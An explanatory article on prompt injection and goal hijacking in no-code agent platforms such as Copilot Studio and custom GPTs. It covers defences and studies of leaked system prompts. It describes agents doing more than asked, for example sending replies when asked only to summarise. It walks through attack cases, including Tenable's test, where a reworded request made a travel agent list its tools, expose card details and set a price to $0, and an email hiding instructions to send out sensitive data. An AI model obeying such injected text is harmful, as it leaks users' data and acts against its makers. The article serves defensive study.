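# Prompt injection and goal hijacking in no-code AI agent platforms

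## What a no-code agent platform is, and what prompt injection and goal hijacking mean

A no-code agent platform is software for building AI agents from written instructions, menus and ready-made connections, with little or no programming. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes replies and also chooses actions, such as looking up a customer's record or sending an email. Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, ServiceNow Now Assist and OpenAI's Workspace Agents let people build agents this way. An agent's maker is the person who builds it, who may work in finance or customer service and may never have programmed. The vendor supplies the platform, and the users are the people who talk to the agent.

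These agents follow plain-language instructions, which makes them easy to build but also gives outsiders a way to manipulate them. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's context that gets the model to follow instructions that conflict with those of the people it works for. The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. Goal hijacking occurs when the injected text makes the agent pursue the attacker's task instead of, or alongside, its assigned one.

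### What the maker assembles

Copilot Studio is a typical example. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* describes it as a graphical, low-code tool for creating agents without data scientists or developers. The user describes the agent in plain language, adds instructions, knowledge sources, tools and triggers, tests it, and publishes it to a website, Microsoft Teams or another channel.

Researchers on Microsoft's Defender security team illustrate most of these parts with an imaginary company that wants an agent to turn emailed invoices into records and answer questions about payment. The maker writes instructions that limit the agent to invoice data and basic finance questions. The platform puts these into the system prompt, the text the model receives before any user's message. The knowledge source is a finance policy file with payment terms and refund procedures. The agent has two tools,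 which are actions the model can request and the platform carries out. One creates or updates records in the company's customer database, and the other sends email. The agent's trigger, the event that starts it without a person asking, is a new message in the invoices mailbox. Microsoft's overview also lists choosing a language model as an option for proficient developers.

Copilot Studio also has topics, which are conversation flows that the maker draws in advance. A shop might have a topic called "Store hours". When a customer asks when the shop opens, the software matches the question to that topic and follows the maker's diagram. It asks which branch the customer means, checks the answer, and shows the hours. An agent that ran only on topics would do little beyond what the maker had drawn.

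Most new agents have more freedom than that. In *A New Way of Building! Child Agents, Instructions, and Descriptions*, a Microsoft conference presentation, Robinson and Geiszler note that new agents use "generative orchestration" by default. In this mode, a language model picks the topics, tools and knowledge for each request and decides their order. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing productivity with Generative AI*, the choice depends on the descriptions, names and parameters of the tools and topics, and the agent can select several at once.

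In a drawn flow, incoming text can determine which branch runs, while under generative orchestration it helps shape the plan. The Defender researchers acknowledge this about their own finance agent. Its instructions limit it to invoices and simple questions, but the orchestrator can chain the agent's parts freely, and under certain conditions an email's content can make the plan exceed that limit.

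### One run, step by step

An ordinary run of the finance agent, with no attacker involved, goes roughly like this.

1. The trigger fires. A supplier's email reaches the invoices mailbox. As Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains, the trigger registers the event and sends the agent a "payload", which contains information about the event together with instructions. The agent receives this payload as a message.
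2. The platform assembles the context. It puts together the system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools, and the payload with the details of the email.
3. The model requests a tool. A language model only produces text and cannot open a database. It therefore writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments: create a record, with this supplier, this amount and this due date.
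4. The platform executes the request. Ordinary software outside the model contacts the customer database and creates the record, using access that somebody granted in advance.
5. The result returns to the context. This may be a confirmation with a record number, or an error message.
6. The loop repeats. The model reads the longer context and makes its next request, this time for an email that confirms receipt. The run ends when the model writes a final response instead of another request, or when it reaches a limit.

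*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a notation for this loop. The paper studies agents that write software, but the notation also fits agents on no-code platforms. An agent is a triple (*L*, *T*, *Σ*), where *L* is the language model, *T* the set of tools and *Σ* the context. When *L* calls a tool *t* with arguments *args*, the tool returns a result *r* = *t*(*args*). The agent then appends the tool's description, the arguments and *r* to *Σ*, and *L* runs again on the updated *Σ*.

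This model has two consequences for security. First, the context only grows during a run, so a sentence that arrived with the first email is still there when the language model makes its fifth request. Second, anyone who can influence *r*, by editing a customer record or a web page that a tool will fetch, can write into *Σ* without opening a chat with the agent.

The Defender researchers compare a tool call to running a command inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer. In this comparison, the sandbox is everything the agent can do, and an attacker who influences the agent's plan can run operations in it. This can happen even if the mail server and the database have no flaws, because they only carry out requests from an agent that has permission to make them.

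The maker sees little of this as it happens. Microsoft's *Tour your agent in Copilot Studio* shows an overview page that lists instructions, knowledge, tools, triggers and topics separately. During tests the maker can also open an activity map, which, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, shows how the agent reacts to a trigger's payload. The model receives a sequence of text instead of such a page, and the parts correspond roughly as follows.

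| On the maker's screen | In the model's context |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Text near the start, inside the system prompt |
| Tools | The name, description and parameters of each tool, in words |
| Knowledge | Passages from a search, once the agent has run one |
| Trigger | A message with details of the event, such as the text of an email |
| Activity map | Earlier tool requests and their results |

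Even knowledge reaches the model through a tool. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that Copilot Studio agents search their knowledge sources with an internal search tool that Zenity had not connected itself. A file the maker added for reference therefore comes back as another tool result, in the same context as the instructions and the stranger's email.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

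Direct injection comes from the person talking to the agent. For example, a furniture shop might instruct its agent to discuss only deliveries and opening hours, and a customer might get it to write limericks by giving it an instruction that conflicts with the shop's.

In indirect injection, the instructions are in content the agent reads while doing its work. For example, a supplier could add a line to an invoice asking any AI that processes it to include a pancake recipe in its reply. If the finance agent's confirmation email contains a recipe, the injection has worked. The supplier never had a conversation with the agent, and the maker may not find out until someone asks about the recipe.

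Event triggers make the distinction between direct and indirect injection a little less clear. The supplier's email both starts the run and supplies the content, and the platform passes it to the agent as a message, much as it would a user's typed words. This still counts as indirect because the agent receives the text as material to process, not as conversation with the sender.

The result is called goal hijacking, however the text came in. The limericks replaced the shop agent's assigned task, while the recipe came alongside the finance agent's task. The second kind of hijack is easy to miss because the invoice still went through. The harm a hijack can do depends mostly on what the maker has attached to the model. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026), injection against a summariser can bias an output, while injection against an agent "can trigger an action".

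Prompt leaking means getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. For example, a customer might persuade the shop's agent to recite its system prompt, and so learn that the agent is allowed to offer ten per cent off to anyone who complains twice. Injection is one way to cause a leak, but a leak doesn't have to change what the agent does afterwards.

Jailbreaking means getting past a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests. A minor example is getting a chatbot to swear when it was trained not to. Specialists disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, says it is, in a passage that Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection* (2025) quotes. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them "two distinct techniques" but acknowledges that each can aid the other.

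In business agents, jailbreaking and injection are best distinguished by whose rule is broken. Jailbreaking breaks a rule that the model's developer trained into it, while injection usually breaks one that the agent's maker wrote. The act that the maker's rule forbids may be harmless in itself. A developer can't train a model to refuse to send email attachments, for example, because many agents are built to send them. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a safety test could therefore still send a price list to the wrong person.

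### Where the terms come from

The terms "goal hijacking" and "prompt leaking" come from Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022). The paper considered systems much simpler than today's agents, in which an application placed a fixed prompt before the user's text and returned whatever the model wrote. Goal hijacking meant, for example, making the model output a string the attacker chose, and prompt leaking meant making it print the application's original instructions. Both were direct injections, and a hijacked application could at worst display the wrong text.

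*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker does not need access to the conversation. By then, developers were connecting models to search engines and document stores, so the models read retrieved text alongside their instructions. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, this blurs the line between data and instructions, which lets an attacker plant text in a source and affect people who later use the application.

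In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the timeline to attacks on agents that use tools and then, from 2025 onwards, to attacks on groups of agents. They warn against reading it as a fixed sequence, since the levels overlap and can occur together. They argue more broadly that injection became a different kind of problem because of how organisations deploy models. Defences for a system that takes in and returns text do not transfer cleanly to one that fetches outside data and acts on it.

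OWASP made goal hijacking a formal category in December 2025, when it put "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01) first in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list with more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), written by a member of the list's review board, quotes OWASP's definition of this as attackers manipulating "an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways". The definition covers manipulation through prompts, deceptive tool outputs, malicious files, forced messages between agents and poisoned outside data. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, defines it more briefly as when an agent "gets steered toward someone else's objectives".

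OWASP's category covers more than hijacking by prompt injection. A false database entry stating that an invoice is three months overdue might lead an agent to make an urgent payment, although the entry contains no instruction. That could count as a goal hijack under ASI01, but it is ordinary deception and would fool a human clerk too. The category also overlaps with other categories on the list. An email that gets an agent to send out a confidential file both hijacks the agent's goal (ASI01) and makes it misuse a legitimate tool (ASI02). OWASP has a separate entry, "Rogue Agents" (ASI10), for agents that stray from their purpose. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises this entry as including both agents that drift and agents that somebody has compromised.

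OWASP keeps an older list of risks for language model applications in general, and prompt injection is again first in the August 2026 edition. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that relatively few incidents have been recorded. OWASP (2026) checked its experts' views against thousands of real incidents for this edition, but in the same announcement Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says that the experts' judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on the third-ranked risk, "excessive agency", which concerns how much a model is able to do. The top rank for injection seems to rest more on what practitioners expect than on a count of past damage. Prompt leaking also has a rough counterpart on the list. The 2025 edition called it "system prompt leakage", and SC World's *OWASP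 updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* includes "hidden context exposure" among the 2026 categories.

### Why these platforms matter

No-code platforms let people without security training connect a model to business data and allow it to act. It is hard to say how many have done so. The market research firm IDC counts 28.6 million active AI agents in enterprises in 2025 and projects more than 2.2 billion by 2030, about 77 times as many, according to figures cited by Microsoft, which sells both agents and the means to secure them. The figures give an idea of the expected scale, but they don't measure no-code use because they cover agents of every kind, including those built by professional programmers.

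In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made in Copilot Studio. The agent watches an inbox for requests from clients, looks up each client's earlier engagements, works out which consultant should take the case, and emails that consultant the relevant background. Nobody has to approve the steps. Zenity Labs later built a simplified copy for security tests, with a list of account representatives as its knowledge source, a tool for reading Salesforce records, a tool for sending email, and a page of detailed instructions. Each of these is a reasonable choice for a customer service agent, but together they produce a program that reads whatever strangers send to it, can read customer records, and can send messages out of the company.

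Such an agent may also act with its maker's access. Microsoft's training page *Add event triggers* states that event triggers run without user interaction and use the maker's authentication, meaning the maker's own login rights. Copilot Studio warns makers about this before they publish, but a maker in the finance department might reasonably read the warning as a technical detail and not realize that an email from outside can start a process that acts with an employee's access.

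Microsoft's security staff see the results of choices like these in real organisations. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists ten misconfigurations they observe, in which small, well-intentioned settings become security gaps. Examples include agents that makers share too widely, agents that anyone can use without logging in, and agents with risky actions or more privileges than their job needs. Under the terms in the Copilot Studio overview, the customer who creates an agent is solely responsible for its design and implementation.

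No-code platforms remove some risks. Makers choose from predefined actions and connectors, which Microsoft argues limits an agent's exposure to arbitrary code, and a deployed agent cannot give itself a new tool unless somebody republishes it. This is an advantage over a program that an employee writes hurriedly from scratch, but it helps less against goal hijacking, because a hijacked agent can do harm with the tools it already has. Microsoft Defender researchers describe a hypothetical attack on a finance agent in which an email that looks like an invoice contains hidden instructions. These make the agent search its knowledge source for unrelated sensitive information and send what it finds to the attacker. In the demonstration, Microsoft's security product blocks the search. Without such a check, the attack would need only a knowledge search and an outgoing email, both of which the maker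 had given the agent for legitimate reasons.

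## Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

An agent on a no-code platform works from text by several authors. The maker wrote the instructions, a user typed a question, and a customer or supplier may have written the record that a tool fetched. The platform can tell these apart when it assembles the context, but the model receives everything as one sequence and has to infer from the text itself which parts have authority.

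### One sequence of tokens

Before a model can process text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. It then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It generates tool requests the same way.

The embedding lookup doesn't depend on who wrote a token, so "refund" gets the same vector in the maker's instructions as in a stranger's email. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokenizer, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages.

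The model then combines the tokens through a calculation called attention, in which each token draws information from earlier ones according to a score. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the score between tokens *i* and *j* as

*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ / √*d*

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the tokens' current vectors and *d* is the vectors' length. The formula has no term for the source of either token. The source can affect the score only through the vectors, if training has taught the model to work it out from the surrounding text.

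Developers put role markers around each part of the context to show, for example, where a user's message begins or a tool result ends. They also train the model to prioritize system text over user text and to use tool results only as information. But the markers are tokens too, and their effect on the model also comes from training.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much of a marker's force comes from its own vector. They placed imitation markers in tool results and converted them into either the reserved tokens that genuine markers use or ordinary word pieces. The text looks identical in the logs either way. In three of four families of openly available models, using ordinary pieces lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. In the fourth, the drop was only 8 points, because the wording still led the model to treat the imitation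 as a marker. Whoever runs the server can therefore weaken imitation markers by converting them into ordinary word pieces, but in some models they keep much of their force.

Wording can even outweigh a genuine marker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify a text's role from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different markers, so only the markers could account for any difference. They then took user messages from real conversations and marked them as tool results. Across four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

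This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command registered as least user-like, and 70% when it registered as most user-like. The four models were of moderate size, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial ones. Ye and colleagues also found that the later text comes in the sequence, the less it registers as system text, and that inserting more system markers did not help. Each rule a maker adds to the end of a long set of instructions may therefore have less effect than the one before.

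### A support agent's context, piece by piece

Suppose a furniture shop builds an agent to help its staff with complaints. The agent can read complaints, issue refunds and send email. An employee asks it to summarise a complaint submitted through the shop's web form. The agent fetches the complaint, and the model is about to choose its next step. Its context now looks roughly like this:

| Piece of the context | Who wrote it | What the shop means it to be |
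|---|---|---|
| Rule that only damaged goods qualify for a refund | The maker | Instruction |
| Names and descriptions of the three tools | The vendor and the maker | Instruction |
| Request to summarise the complaint | The employee | Instruction |
| Earlier request to fetch the complaint | The model | Record of a past step |
| Account of a table with a cracked leg | The customer | Data |
| [ATTACKER'S TEXT] | Whoever filled in the form | Data |

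The model does not receive the second and third columns. Role markers separate some of the rows, but not the last two, because they belong to the same tool result.

To choose its next token, the model adds up information from all these rows. Following Pant and colleagues, the sum at each attention step splits into two parts:

new information = Σ (weight × content of trusted tokens) + Σ (weight × content of outside tokens)

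If the second part were always zero, the agent could not report that the table had a cracked leg. The outside text has to affect the agent's output, and the attacker's text affects it too. Training makes the model likely to summarise both, but the next tokens could also form a refund request, and nothing in the sequence rules that out.

### A notation for the two kinds of injection

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, describe an agent's choice as a function of its inputs. In simplified form,

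*a* = *A*(*S*, *U*, *C*)

where *S* is the system instruction, *U* the user's request, *C* the external context, such as a fetched record, and *a* the resulting action. The action is either a tool request with its arguments or no tool request at all. For tasks with several steps, the agent's history of earlier requests and results becomes a fourth input.

The attacker cannot change the agent *A*, the system instruction *S* or the tools, but can add text *δ* to one of the other inputs. The symbol ⊕ denotes this addition.

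- Direct injection: *a* = *A*(*S*, *U* ⊕ *δ*, ∅). The external context is empty.
- Indirect injection: *a* = *A*(*S*, *U*, *C* ⊕ *δ*). The user's own request is harmless.

An injection succeeds if *a* becomes the action the attacker wanted. In the furniture shop, *δ* is the last row of the table and *a* might be a refund.

The platform joins *S*, *U* and *C* end to end, although the commas make them look like separate inputs, as they would be in an ordinary program. The model therefore receives *δ* in the same sequence whichever input contains it. When an email triggers a run, a stranger's words even appear where *U* would normally be.

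Ying and colleagues observed that current agents can often identify an injection when asked about it, yet still act on it while using tools.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases once had a similar problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database, and websites used to build those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL could therefore get the database to run it. This is SQL injection, and programmers have a reliable remedy in the parameterised query:

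`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE name = ?`

The database parses the command while the question mark is still a placeholder, so the visitor's text can only fill in a value. If a visitor types a command to delete every order, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

Language models don't separate instructions from data the way databases do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model has no built-in way to treat that text as data, because for a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prefer instructions or highlight which text is data, but he says these methods add a distinction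 that the underlying technology doesn't have. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

No-code platforms can obscure this difference because makers enter instructions and knowledge in separate boxes, which look much like a command with a placeholder for data. The platform removes that separation when it assembles the model's context.

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The customer in the furniture shop can't issue refunds, but the agent that reads the customer's text can. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually fix this by making the program check who is behind each request. A language model has to infer that from the same mix of instructions and data that confused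 it, which is why he calls it "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they couldn't tolerate the remaining risk.

### What a platform's screens can and cannot change

These facts support an argument that no setting in a maker's text boxes can remove the weakness. It has four premises.

1. The instructions, descriptions and knowledge that a maker enters reach the model as text in its context.
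2. The model processes this text and outside text with the same learned calculation, and nothing fixed in that calculation keeps outside text from affecting the next action.
3. Outside text has to affect what the agent does, because an agent that ignored complaints would be useless for handling them.
4. Rules and training examples cover a finite number of cases, while an attacker can phrase a request in indefinitely many ways.

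Nothing the maker writes, including labels and dividers around outside text, can therefore guarantee that the model will treat that text only as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and dividers as useful engineering practices that fall short of a hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains that if a model learns to tell instructions from data by their content, an attacker can in principle forge that content. The paper adds that such separation may still work in practice much of the time.

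The argument doesn't apply to every setting on a platform. If the maker disconnects the refund tool, a hijacked agent can't issue refunds, no matter how the model interprets the complaint. Disconnecting the tool limits the damage, but the model remains just as easy to mislead.

Pant and colleagues turn a version of the argument into a theorem. They require that an agent's control decisions, such as whether to use a tool, stay the same when an outsider rewrites a message without changing its meaning. Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

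½ × (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of representation have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Any overlap therefore means some errors. The rest of the proof relies on the shared calculation and the finite number of training examples.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee. It doesn't establish how often attacks on a support agent would succeed, which could be half the time or once in a million attempts. Very few systems that learn from examples come with a guarantee for every possible input, and many are useful anyway. When Pant and colleagues tried five known injection techniques on two small models, both models refused the harmful request every time.

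### Separate channels inside the model

Most models today process instructions and data in the same calculation, but researchers are trying to change this. The platform already knows where each piece of the context came from, so it could pass the model a source label separately from the text. An attacker could then still write text that looks like an instruction, but could not change its label. This is the strongest reply to the argument, because it would give models something closer to the separation a database keeps between commands and data.

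*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data from instructions by rotating the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaving those of instruction tokens unchanged. In models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that were not trained on any attacks, this reduced average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

ASIDE models still followed some injected instructions, although in the one examined, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens from the first layer. A model can therefore encode which tokens are data without giving that information enough weight. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation their theorem calls for.

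Later designs use the label within the attention calculation. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang and colleagues sort tokens into four groups: the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's input and external content. They add a learned term to the attention score,

*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ / √*d* + *b*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the two tokens' labels. The term *b* is strongly negative when the model's own output draws on external content, and close to zero for permitted combinations. They report attack success near zero on four sets of indirect injections, with general usefulness comparable to that of the original model. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) takes another route and feeds system text, user text and other material to the model in parallel streams. This lowered attack success on nearly every benchmark, again without training on attacks.

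*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding published test. A model runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and some matter more than others for following instructions. The paper's method gives each head learned "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that scale how much the head draws from trusted and untrusted text. Some heads can therefore largely exclude untrusted text while others continue to use it.

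They tested the gates with adaptive attacks, in which a second model learned to rewrite injections until they worked. The table shows the highest success rate any attacker reached. SecAlign is a defence that trains the model to ignore injected instructions.

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

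These large improvements suggest that the weakness need not stay as bad as it is now, but they don't guarantee protection. Attackers with full access to the inner workings of GPT-OSS-20B still reached a 50% success rate against the gates, although they needed about three times as much computing power as without the gates. The defenses can also make models less useful. On one benchmark of agent tasks, the gates cut Llama's completion rate without any attack from 33.7% to 18.3%, though on two others the rate stayed close to the original or rose. ASIDE did much worse when Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B. The model largely lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of tasks on a standard agent benchmark.

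A maker can't add any of this by writing better instructions, because it requires changes inside the model and a platform that passes the labels along. The labels also have to reflect who wrote a text, not just where it appears in the context. If a platform labelled every incoming message as user input, a supplier's email that triggered a run would get a user's authority.

### What separation would leave unsolved

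Even a model that never followed instructions in outside text could be misled by false claims in it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is a claim, not an instruction, like a false database entry about an overdue invoice. Unless an agent can check such claims, it will ignore some genuine approvals or accept some false ones.

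Their experiments suggest that training a model to resist injections doesn't teach it this kind of judgment. They asked an email assistant only to summarise messages, some of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply anyway in 54% of those cases, and the SecAlign version did so in 88%. For similar messages without the false claim, the rates were 50% and 85%. The claim therefore made little difference, and the larger failure was that both models did more than the user had asked.

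Some tasks also require an agent to follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing software. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their gates don't suit such cases and don't determine which sources deserve trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can also corrupt the details of a legitimate action. If the furniture shop's agent takes the refund amount from the complaint form, a customer can enter a higher price.

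## Users who talk an agent out of its rules

In direct injection, the attacker is the agent's own user. A public-facing agent has to accept messages from anyone who opens the chat, and a user who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. In 2023, a sales chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website agreed to sell a new car for $1. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists the incident among past failures. The vendor withdrew the chatbot. An agent with tools may also be able to change the price in the company's records.

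### Tenable's travel agent

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports a test of this kind, published in December 2025. Researchers at the security company built a travel agent in Copilot Studio and connected it to a mock file in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents and lists. The file held invented customer names and card details. The agent had a knowledge base of extras, such as spa days, with their prices, and three tools:

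- "create item" logged a new reservation.
- "get item" fetched a reservation by its number, so that the agent could send a summary.
- "update item" changed a reservation, for example its dates or the number of guests.

According to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, the researchers also gave the agent written instructions, including strict rules to verify a customer's identity before disclosing or changing anything.

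They then chatted with the agent as a customer would. When they asked what tools it had, it refused to answer. They reworded the question using a variant of a known injection, and the agent listed the name and description of every action it could perform. Next they asked for the details of reservations 23 to 25 and received the card information for all three. Finally, they got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

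Tenable tested only one agent, which it had designed itself, and the company sells products for securing such agents. The test shows that these failures can happen on a no-code platform with little effort, but not how often they happen in agents that businesses use.

### Three results with different causes

Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes all three results to simple prompt injections. Only the first fits that description neatly. In that case, the agent refused to list its tools, then listed them when asked the same question in different words.

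The card details came from an ordinary request, which Tenable describes as "No tricks, no hacks". The researchers had chosen "get item" over a similar action called "get items" because they expected it to limit users to one reservation at a time. It returned one record per call, but the agent called it three times and put the results in one message. A limit of one call per message would not have helped much, since a customer could have asked for reservation 23 and then for reservation 24 in the next message.

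The underlying fault was missing access control: no software checked whether the person asking was entitled to the record. The identity rule existed only as prose, and none of the three tools could establish who was typing. At most, the agent could have asked for a name and compared it with the one in the file. In simplified form, the tool worked like this:

get(*id*) → the record with number *id*

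A version with access control would need a second input:

get(*id*, *u*) → the record with number *id*, but only if it belongs to customer *u*

The platform has to take *u* from the customer's login and attach it after the model has written its request. If the model filled in *u*, a customer could try to talk it into entering someone else's name.

The message that triggered the price change, which Tenable calls an injection, worked only because the agent had permission to update every field of a reservation. Customers needed to change their dates, but the permission that allowed this also let the agent change the price they paid.

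| Result | What allowed it | What a check in code would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | A reworded question overcame the agent's refusal | A reply that contains the tools' names or descriptions |
| Reservations 23 to 25 | The tool returned any record, as often as the agent called it | Any record that does not belong to the logged-in customer |
| Price of $0 | The update permission covered every field | Any change to a field other than dates and guests |

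The checks on records and fields would hold even if a user completely fooled the model, because they don't depend on how anyone phrases a request. The check on the tool list is weaker because software can easily spot an exact tool name in a reply but could miss a paraphrase or a translation. Tenable's own advice focuses on narrowing permissions, down to specific fields where necessary.

### What studies of custom GPTs found

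Studies of custom GPTs have larger samples. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people build from written instructions, uploaded files and tools, without writing code. OpenAI introduced them in November 2023 and later opened a store for them. Most of the studies measure prompt leaking, because researchers can send the same request to thousands of agents and check whether each one reveals its hidden instructions.

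For *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 216 GPTs within weeks of the launch, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 made by others. With up to three attempts on each, they extracted the instructions from 210 (97.2%), although some of the instructions included an explicit rule against sharing them. They also obtained uploaded files from all 24 GPTs in which they tried.

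They then tested a popular defensive rule on GPTs they had set up themselves. Four of the paper's authors, all experienced in attacking language models, had ten attempts each. When the GPT could run code, all four obtained its instructions. When it couldn't, three failed and the fourth succeeded on the ninth attempt. All four got the uploaded file in both set-ups. The rule therefore had some effect, but removing the code tool made more difference.

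Later researchers used bigger samples. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) collected 14,904 GPTs for *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, although their results by category add up to about 4,650. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried simple requests first, then disguised ones when those failed. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) studied the store's top-ranked GPTs in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*.

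The newest of these studies goes beyond OpenAI. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six platforms. Four of the platforms were agent builders from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which offer tools and workflows as well as instructions.

| Study | Sample | Share that disclosed their instructions |
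|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | 216 custom GPTs | 97.2% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues, 2025 | About 4,650 custom GPTs | 92.9% |
| Wei and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 custom GPTs | 98.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 96 top-ranked custom GPTs | 80.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 1,200 applications on six platforms | 81% to 93.5%, depending on the platform |

The differences between the rows don't form a trend, because the researchers tried harder in some studies than in others. Wu and colleagues' figure is for one basic request. Their most effective technique worked on 84% of the GPTs that had resisted that request.

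A model can also invent plausible instructions, so a reply that looks like a leak might not be one. Wei and colleagues checked for this by repeating the extraction on a sample of GPTs and comparing the results, which mostly matched closely. Yang and colleagues asked developers for confirmation where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if consistent text appeared in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers agreed.

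Results for uploaded files vary more. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports leaks from 412 of 1,000 GPTs, a much lower rate than the earlier 24 out of 24. Other researchers tried to download the original files and had little success, for reasons they couldn't identify. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) traces those failures to an access-control mechanism OpenAI had built into the platform. This software check blocked downloads more reliably than written rules had prevented leaks, though file contents could still leak in other ways.

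### Why it matters if an agent reveals its instructions

A leak lets a competitor copy the agent, which is the harm most of these studies emphasise. A leak is useful to an attacker mainly because it reveals what the agent can be asked to do. The researchers learned from Tenable's list that the agent could fetch and update reservations. Wu and colleagues asked GPTs for the functions and parameters of 40 custom tools and for details of 24 files, and obtained them in every case.

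An agent's instructions also reveal the rules an attacker has to get around. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a banking chatbot whose system prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Anyone who reads the prompt learns the limit and may suspect that the bank relies on the model rather than the payment software to enforce it.

Some makers put access secrets, such as passwords to outside services, in their instructions. Yang and colleagues found such secrets in 1.6% of the applications that leaked. One popular travel planner's instructions contained the developer's key for a map service, and anyone who extracted the text could have used the key at the developer's expense. Another 5.1% exposed details of their workflows, such as which tools they called and with what inputs.

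Still, keeping the instructions secret would give limited protection. OWASP says users can infer many of an agent's restrictions from how it responds to them. A customer could easily guess that a travel agent can look up bookings, and Tenable's request for three reservations would have worked without the list of tools. OWASP therefore considers the real risk to be underlying weaknesses, such as stored passwords or permission checks left to the model. Its 2026 list broadens the category to any hidden context that an attacker can read back, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

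### Is this the maker's mistake?

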